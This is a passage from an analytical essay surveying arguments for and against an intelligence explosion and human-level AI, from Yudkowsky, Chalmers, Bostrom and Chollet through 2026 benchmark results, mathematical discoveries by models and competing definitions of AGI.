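In 2013, Yudkowsky restated the dispute as a question about returns on investment. If an AI system uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, and uses the resulting intelligence to do the same again, how much does each round yield? He presented this as an open problem and complained that almost nobody had tried to model it formally.

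He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. (Turing had made a similar comparison for ideas in a single mind.) The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team brought *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. After those 14 doublings, the count had grown by a factor of about 16,000.

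The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed depends on the delay before reinvestment as well as on the return. The delay is short for an AI system that improves by rewriting its software and long for one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities. The first is a "fizzle", which happens if *k* is below 1. He illustrated it with returns that rise only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI system that puts in 1,000 units of work would get back about 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000). If it reinvests those as well, the return rises to about 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. In this world, engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such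 machines would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. The third possibility is an explosion, with *k* far above 1 and short delays. In support of it, Yudkowsky argued that larger gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more evolutionary effort, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that people had invented farming, science and computers without being able to use the gains to make their brains bigger or faster, as an AI system could.

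The second of these arguments is better. Different problems are hard for evolution and for engineers, and Yudkowsky called his own summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". But he was right that economic history contains no example of people redesigning their own brains, so we can't use it to estimate the returns. He also warned against taking the reactor analogy too literally, because an intelligent system will look for a way around whatever limits it, whereas uranium doesn't try to push out the control rod. Whether the system finds an easy way around depends on the obstacle.

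### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers had meanwhile put the argument into a form that obliges an opponent to say which step fails. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers writes "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI (the equivalence premise).
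2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

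Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the beings who wonder about it will all live on such planets, so our own existence tells us little about how hard the process was. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that this objection and worries about complexity left the evolutionary argument with only a secondary role.

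Nearly all the famous objections are to this first premise, and Chalmers classifies those of Lucas, Dreyfus, Penrose and Searle this way. Few people have objected to the extension premise, which corresponds to step 2 of Good's argument.

Objections to an explosion mostly concern the amplification premise. If every machine can design a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its creator, then enough generations will lead to AI++. This argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred steps, and only for one type of system.

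The proportionality thesis is about how much intelligence each generation gains, and leaves open how long each generation takes. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and does 10% more work in a year, but each new design takes 21% more work than the last. Every generation then takes 10% longer than the one before. The thesis holds for every generation, yet if the first takes a year, the machines need almost a thousand years to become a hundred times more intelligent. To justify "soon", Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. Faster hardware would shorten every generation by some factor, but it wouldn't stop each one from taking longer than the last.

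### His three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers divides the obstacles to an explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles concern intelligence itself. There might be an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these, but suspects that a 10% increase in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He observes that Turing designed a computer, while an average person, not very different from him in ability, would have designed nothing of importance.

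This example doesn't weaken the sceptic's case, because it compares two people at a single moment. Testing for diminishing returns requires knowing whether each invention was harder than the one before, and the gap between Turing and his neighbours doesn't show that.

The correlation obstacle is that one ability might explode while others lag behind. Chalmers answers that a system brilliant at designing other systems needn't be good at making peace if it can design one that is. He leaves open how strong such links between abilities are. That question becomes harder if, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes, even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks.

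Chalmers calls manifestation obstacles "defeaters". Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motives. For example, people might ban the research, or a machine might see no advantage in creating its successor. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely reason an explosion wouldn't happen. When he discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't impose one, for fear that another country would develop the technology first.

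Resource shortages matter more to the later debate than Chalmers's classification suggests. If research stalls for lack of chips or electricity, he can count that as a defeater, and his conclusion that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters" stays true even if no superintelligence appears. He admits in a footnote that one could class resource limits either way. He also notes that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

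### Twenty-six commentaries

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper. By Chalmers's count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. Several of the others gave reasons to doubt the first premise, arguing that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that if these things are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in.

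The AI researcher Drew McDermott challenged the amplification premise. He objected that ever smaller improvements approach a limit, as they do in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since each machine must exceed its maker by at least δ. That answers the formal objection but doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next machine. Chalmers added that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The philosopher Thorstad later focused on it in a criticism of both Chalmers and Bostrom.

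A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of Good's argument that may be more damaging than most of the published replies. It defines a "superteacher" as one who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, superteachers would produce still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that pupils' brains have a limited capacity, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. A defender of Good would have to show that AI design differs on both counts.

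Chalmers argued that even if intelligence hit a ceiling, greater speed could still put machines far beyond us. His example was a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, even if none of its individual thoughts were cleverer than theirs. But much of that project consisted of building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone could not have finished those in a second.

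### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership and gave it a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves.

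Suppose that, after the crossover, optimization power equals *cI*, where *I* is intelligence and *c* is a constant. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, intelligence improves at a rate of (*c*/*k*)*I*. Because this rate is proportional to *I*, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time of (*k*/*c*) × ln 2.

Now let recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises, so that it equals *k*/*I*. The rate of improvement becomes (*c*/*k*)*I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from *I*₀, the solution is

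*I* = *I*₀ ÷ (1 − (*c*/*k*)*I*₀*t*)

which goes to infinity when *t* reaches *k*/(*cI*₀). A sceptic would choose the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The machine's growing effort and the growing difficulty then cancel out, and improvement is linear. With a first doubling of one year, the three cases compare as follows.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time for ten doublings |
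|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises | Faster than exponential | Just under 2 years |
| Constant | Exponential | 10 years |
| Rises with intelligence | Linear | 1,023 years |

Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low if AI was missing only one key idea, or if a system that had just learned to read could absorb everything people had written. He used the history of computing as an example of falling recalcitrance. If computers kept doubling in power under roughly constant effort, each unit of added power must have taken less effort than the one before.

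*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* objects that the effort wasn't constant, and that chips may have improved exponentially because the industry put exponentially more work into them. It cites a finding that production doubles faster than costs halve in a range of industries where costs fall exponentially. If effort and performance both grow exponentially at the same rate, the formula gives constant recalcitrance, which removes the case for a finite-time explosion. The paper also allows that recalcitrance could rise, since returns often diminish as work on a system accumulates.

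The formula can't settle any of this, because nobody can measure recalcitrance except by dividing effort by progress after the fact. It is useful because people who use it have to state their disagreement in the same terms. For example, Hanson's claim that improvements get harder becomes a claim about how fast recalcitrance rises.

### Slowdown and complexity

In *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012), Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti said that none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI was really compelling, but they doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. They thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested that progress slows as the goal gets closer.

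They draw a conclusion about what happens after human-level AI from evidence that predates it. That evidence applies only if the slowdown came from the difficulty of the problem itself. If it came from a shortage of good researchers, a large supply of artificial researchers would relieve it. Difficulties in neuroscience matter much less if engineers can build intelligent machines without copying the brain.

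Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They said that progress in understanding a natural system slows because each deeper level requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They thought that human-level software would need a thorough scientific understanding of human cognition, and expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

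This argument combines two objections. The claim that engineers must first understand human cognition is an objection to human-level AI, and a machine that reached that level through training or artificial evolution would refute it. The complexity brake could still hold after such a machine was built. If each advance requires more specialised knowledge than the last, machine researchers will have to acquire that knowledge too.

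The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Allen and Greaves were attacking, replied that the brain can't be as complicated as they supposed. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and only part of that describes the brain, so the brain's design must contain a great deal of repetition. This is a fair reply to the idea that every circuit in the brain needs its own explanation, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to understand, since a short program can behave in ways that nobody can work out. Kurzweil's figure also has no bearing on whether AI research gets harder once AI reaches human level.

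### Walsh's six arguments

The AI researcher Toby Walsh collected six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Three of them are much weaker once machines can do AI research as well as the best humans.

Walsh's first argument was that speed isn't intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. But an AI researcher who thinks faster does more research in the same time. He also argued that it is anthropocentric to treat the human level as a special point beyond which machines rapidly improve themselves. The human level isn't special on a scale of intelligence, but it matters in practice because it is roughly where machines could take over a job that only people have been able to do. His third argument was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability at it. This is true, and it is a good reason not to infer an explosion from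 a machine that only chats or plays games well, but an automated AI researcher is by definition good at making such improvements.

The remaining three would still apply. Walsh argued that returns may diminish, as Hanson and McDermott had. He also argued that intelligence may have fundamental limits. It surely does in some cases, since no intellect can predict a fair die better than chance, but this doesn't show where the limits lie for AI research. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to them. Finally, Walsh pointed out that some computational problems grow so fast in difficulty that even exponentially improving machines can't keep up. That would prevent an explosion only if designing better AI is such a problem and approximate solutions don't suffice.

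Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He reached similar conclusions but considered a singularity more likely.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, creator of the deep learning software Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He granted that civilisation might eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single person, but denied that they would then rapidly advance on their own. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

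Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nobody faces all possible problems. For example, Laplace's rule estimates a coin's chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. Whatever the coin's bias, the estimate approaches it as the flips accumulate. Someone who instead treats every possible sequence as equally likely still expects 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns. It therefore places no useful limit on AI, because the actual world is full of patterns and some methods detect far more of them than others.

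Chollet next argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment, so nobody can increase it just by improving a brain. Yudkowsky conceded that any learner needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot or acquire it slowly. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it.

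The example supports him on the time needed but not on the amount of experience. DeepMind, which built the program, says it played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program could do it because a computer can simulate Go perfectly at almost no cost. An AI system trying to improve AI has to train models to find out whether its ideas work, which can be slow and expensive. So a weaker form of Chollet's point still holds. The need for experience limits how fast AI can improve, and how much it does so depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are.

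Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its outstanding problems. This argument is weak because human brains are all about the same size and run at about the same speed, so we can infer little from differences among people about a mind a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning, applied to the achievements of the smartest chimpanzees, wouldn't show that no human could walk on the Moon.

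A better argument was that designing a human-level AI takes a whole civilisation, working over a long time with many tools. No individual has ever done it, and on this view a single superhuman AI system couldn't design its successor alone either. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation had also spent centuries on Go, and that large groups of people combine their thinking inefficiently. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their play online. These points weaken the comparison between one machine and one person, but a machine would still depend on the parts of civilisation that make its chips and supply its electricity.

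Chollet's evidence about rates of progress was the most relevant to an explosion. He argued that science improves itself, because its discoveries yield better instruments and methods, yet its progress is roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He generalised that self-improving systems progress linearly or level off, because when one part improves, another always becomes a bottleneck.

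Yudkowsky rejected the generalisation by pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially. This growth refutes a universal law of linear progress, but it isn't evidence for an explosion, because constant recalcitrance would produce exponential growth and a growing population supplied part of the effort. He said he would "broadly agree with respect to recent history" about science itself. He blamed bureaucracy and human brains, which can't hold all of a field's knowledge and have to relearn it each generation.

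Those explanations may be correct, and AI systems that can copy their knowledge would avoid at least the last problem. But the reply contains no evidence that these explanations account for the whole slowdown. If discoveries also become harder to make, machine scientists will face the same difficulty, so Chollet's observation about science remains a serious reason to doubt an explosion.

Chollet's claim about bottlenecks is also partly right, but he went too far when he wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still used ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which is still enormous. He also guessed that making the computers a thousand times faster, with the researchers unchanged, would speed up progress by a factor of at most 5.

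The figure of 50 implies that thinking takes up nearly all of the research time. Suppose research consists of thinking and of waiting for computers, one after the other. If waiting takes 2% of the time, thinking a thousand times faster makes research about 48 times faster. If waiting takes 20%, research becomes just under 5 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking couldn't raise that above 5. Researchers might do better by choosing smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected them to, but only if small experiments can answer their questions.

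Chollet later stated his position more moderately in an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*. He said that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In 2017, neither he nor Yudkowsky had data on how much of AI research consisted of waiting.

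## 2012 to 2026: how deep learning weakened objections to human-level AI

Between 2012 and 2026, engineers built machines that did things earlier sceptics had thought impossible. Most of the older objections combine a prediction that machines will fail at something with an argument for why they must. A machine that succeeds refutes the prediction, but it refutes the argument only if the argument implied that a machine of that kind would fail. Hubert Dreyfus's case against explicit rules, for example, has held up better than his low expectations of AI, because deep networks acquire skills without anyone writing the rules.

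### Perception, language, knowledge and theory

Dreyfus thought that people see what matters in a situation before they reason about it, and that programs couldn't. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Within three years the best networks made fewer of these errors than a person who had practised the task. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, then worked much as Dreyfus said a strong player does. One network suggested a few promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program searched ahead only from those moves. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the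 world, by four games to one. The prediction that machines would lack this kind of intuition failed, although networks still misclassify some images that people find easy.

Another old expectation was that machines would never handle ordinary language because it takes common sense. In 2012, the computer scientist Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a test made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Replacing "big" with "small" changes what "it" refers to, and they hoped that a program couldn't get such questions right from word statistics alone. By about 2020, language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, were answering around 90% correctly, not far below people. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego ran Turing's imitation game, and interrogators took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time,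 according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The interrogators were therefore right 27% of the time, while Turing had predicted that they would be right up to 70% of the time by about 2000. The researchers had told the model to play a particular character, and it did much worse without that instruction. A short chat also doesn't test most uses of common sense, such as noticing in the middle of a long job that the plan no longer makes sense.

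James Lighthill had said that when an AI program worked well, its programmers had usually put the knowledge in. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to do the same for common sense, entering it by hand in a project called Cyc. His team wrote millions of facts and rules over the following decades without producing anything like general common sense. Language models learned far more from text that nobody had prepared for them. They now correctly answer over 90% of the questions in a popular set of exams covering dozens of subjects, so *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced harder ones. Hand-written structure is still useful. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle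 has its own rule to work out from a few examples. The program costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic programs, and they got their best result by combining theirs with a neural network.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had expected human-level software to require a thorough scientific understanding of human cognition. Engineers have made a lot of progress without one. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who thinks general intelligence has already arrived, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing had expected that people would not fully understand how learning machines work. Engineers may still need a theory if more training doesn't produce the remaining abilities. Without one, nobody can predict with much confidence what the next model will fail at.

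### Mathematical insight and originality

Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can't originate anything and the Gödel arguments of Lucas and Penrose all concern discovery. Mathematics is a good way to test them, because a competent person can check a result without trusting whoever found it. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. That competition is for school students and its organisers already have the answers, so it doesn't test originality very well. In 2026, models began to settle questions that nobody had been able to answer.

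The easiest of these to check is about the Jacobian conjecture. In three dimensions, the conjecture concerns rules that move every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point, with each new coordinate given by a polynomial. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squashes space near each point, and is zero where the rule flattens space. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some other polynomial rule must undo the first. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* recounts that well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors, and that Stephen Smale put the problem on his 1998 list for the new century. A counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two different points that end up in the same place,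 since no rule can then separate them.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, posted such a counterexample and credited the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the formula sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, neither of them at Anthropic, confirmed the result. The formula is beyond dispute, but the account of how the model found it, and with how much help, comes from an employee of Anthropic, which sells the model. The two-dimensional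 version of the conjecture is still open.

According to The Week, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines are better than people at checking them all. He is right that a counterexample takes only one lucky find, whereas a proof has to cover every case, but no machine could have checked all the polynomials. The formula has degree seven, and a general rule of that degree in three variables has 360 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² candidates. Lighthill thought this explosion of possibilities would defeat AI. Something must have narrowed the search enormously for it to succeed, perhaps the model, the way Alpöge put the question, or both.

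Other results depend more on laboratories' claims about their own models. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an Erdős conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements resembling square grids gave about as many such pairs as possible. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. (This is the claim that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice.) In October, thezvi's *AI #190* noted that OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of problems at once. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could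 contain errors. Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust the company about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

OpenAI claimed in its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch AI, which runs the test, got almost the same figure on its corrected set of 43 problems. The best score when the test came out in July 2025 was about 5%.

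If Lovelace's remark was a prediction about all computers, it is now false in the sense that matters for research. Language models may well work by recombining patterns from their training data, but this doesn't mean they must fail on new problems, as is often claimed. The counterexample wasn't in the training data, since nobody had it. Human mathematicians also work from what others have written. A narrower version of the objection remains, which is that the model didn't choose the problem. A friend of Alpöge's brought it up, and Alpöge gave it to the model. Deciding which questions deserve an answer is a large part of research, and solving a famous problem hardly tests that ability.

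No finite list of successes by machines affects Lucas's argument. If a consistent machine proved a thousand famous theorems, Lucas could still produce a sentence that it can't prove, and he could do it again after another thousand. This doesn't support his argument, because the same would be true if machines did all the mathematics in the world.

Penrose took a bigger risk of being proved wrong. Mathematics was his main example of an understanding that computers can't have, so he gave a reason to expect them to fail at hard open problems. Computers have since solved some of these problems. A defender could answer that the model found its formula without understanding it, but would then be giving up the prediction and keeping only a claim about what goes on inside the machine.

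John Searle had made that kind of claim from the start. He had already granted that a program could give perfect answers in Chinese, so a perfect answer about polynomials does not weaken his argument.

### Has human level arrived?

By 2025, some people agreed about what the models could do but disagreed about whether to call them human-level. They often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only some writers treat as a synonym for human-level AI.

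*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI system as AGI if it can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
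|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense, which is part of general knowledge. Neither model got any marks for avoiding invented facts or for storing memories from one session to the next, such as the name of someone the user introduced the day before.

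The total depends on the choice to count every ability equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should be called generally intelligent, when the scoring takes off only 10 points for it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% and no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine them. The choice of method matters a great deal, because multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give both models zero, and the total would show no progress between them.

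*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success by picking a favourable few. It also notes that the definition doesn't say whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. An automated researcher would have to work without such prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Recursive AI", which can do all of AI research and development without people, as a separate concept that might come before or after AGI. In August 2026 their website still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that several others had overtaken by then.

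In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego took the opposite view, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence by any standard people apply to one another. As Johnson summarises it, they sort the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and conversation; expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think that models have passed the first two tiers and that few people reach the third.

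They also say general intelligence doesn't require perfection or knowledge of every field, since no person has either. A body isn't needed either, because Stephen Hawking did physics through text and a speech synthesiser. Models invent facts, but people have false memories and still think well.

These are good replies to anyone who demands more of a machine than any actual person can do. The reply about false memories is weaker, because it matters how often the errors happen and whether the system can tell when it is guessing. The comment and the scoring scheme may conflict less than they seem to. A person who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury may still reason well, and nobody would say they had stopped being intelligent, but they would find it very hard to hold down a job. Chen and his colleagues are asking whether machines are intelligent in the way this person is, while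 human-level AI would also have to be able to hold down a job.

Most of the other verdicts also depend on where the writer puts the threshold. Researchers at Google DeepMind call a system "competent" AGI when it beats the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says that models have reached only an earlier stage of DeepMind's scheme, "emerging" AGI. The consultancy Forrester gives its verdict in the title of *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The economics blog Noahpinion calls AGI "certainly here", but remarks that the world looks much the same. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, grants that models are improving rapidly and says that he and his co-author are not AI sceptics. His doubts are about how quickly organisations can change to use the models.

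### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

François Chollet has long tried to measure what machines still lack. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the aim, work out how the game behaves and then win. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%.

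ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. Much of the press compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did this too, and points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

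Preserving Astra's earlier reasoning seems to have mattered far more than giving it more reasoning effort. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning.

ARC Prize had also tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. The foundation had guessed that the number of moves would still separate people from machines, because a machine might need much more trial and error to solve a game. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels.

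The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, which was consistent with its statement at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. But the result counts against the older claim that machines can do only what they have practised, because none of the games in the scored set were public.

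### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, suggests that the question of when machines reach the human level is badly posed. They take intelligence to be the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, so any single score depends on how someone lists and weights the goals. They would presumably object to the table of ten abilities for the same reason.

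Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to mistakes that look absurd. Researchers can alter a photograph in a way that no person would notice and cause a network to mislabel it completely. Critics took this as proof that the network had never learned the concept. But a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people but don't make anyone doubt that people are intelligent. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence of broader ability in a machine, even if the two go together in humans.

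This is a sound warning against judging a machine by its single best or worst result. We can still ask whether a system, however strange, can do AI research as well as current human researchers.

### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, believes machines can reach human-level intelligence, but the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to it. He thinks a machine needs to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and to plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

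In talks in 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason for doubt. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* pieces has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being right. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model can never repair a mistake. Newer models write long chains of reasoning in which they check and revise their work, and on hard problems they often do better when they write more. LeCun's argument about the physical world doesn't depend on this formula. If he is right about that, human-level AI will require a different method, and nobody knows how long that would take.

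Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since at least 2018 that deep learning is superficial and breaks down on cases unlike its training data. He co-wrote the ten-ability definition, but Forrester complains that he then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. The criticism is fair for requirements such as making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which almost nobody could meet. Even if Marcus sets the threshold too high, he could still be right that deep learning is unreliable, and there is better evidence for that claim.

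### What is still missing, and whether AI research needs it

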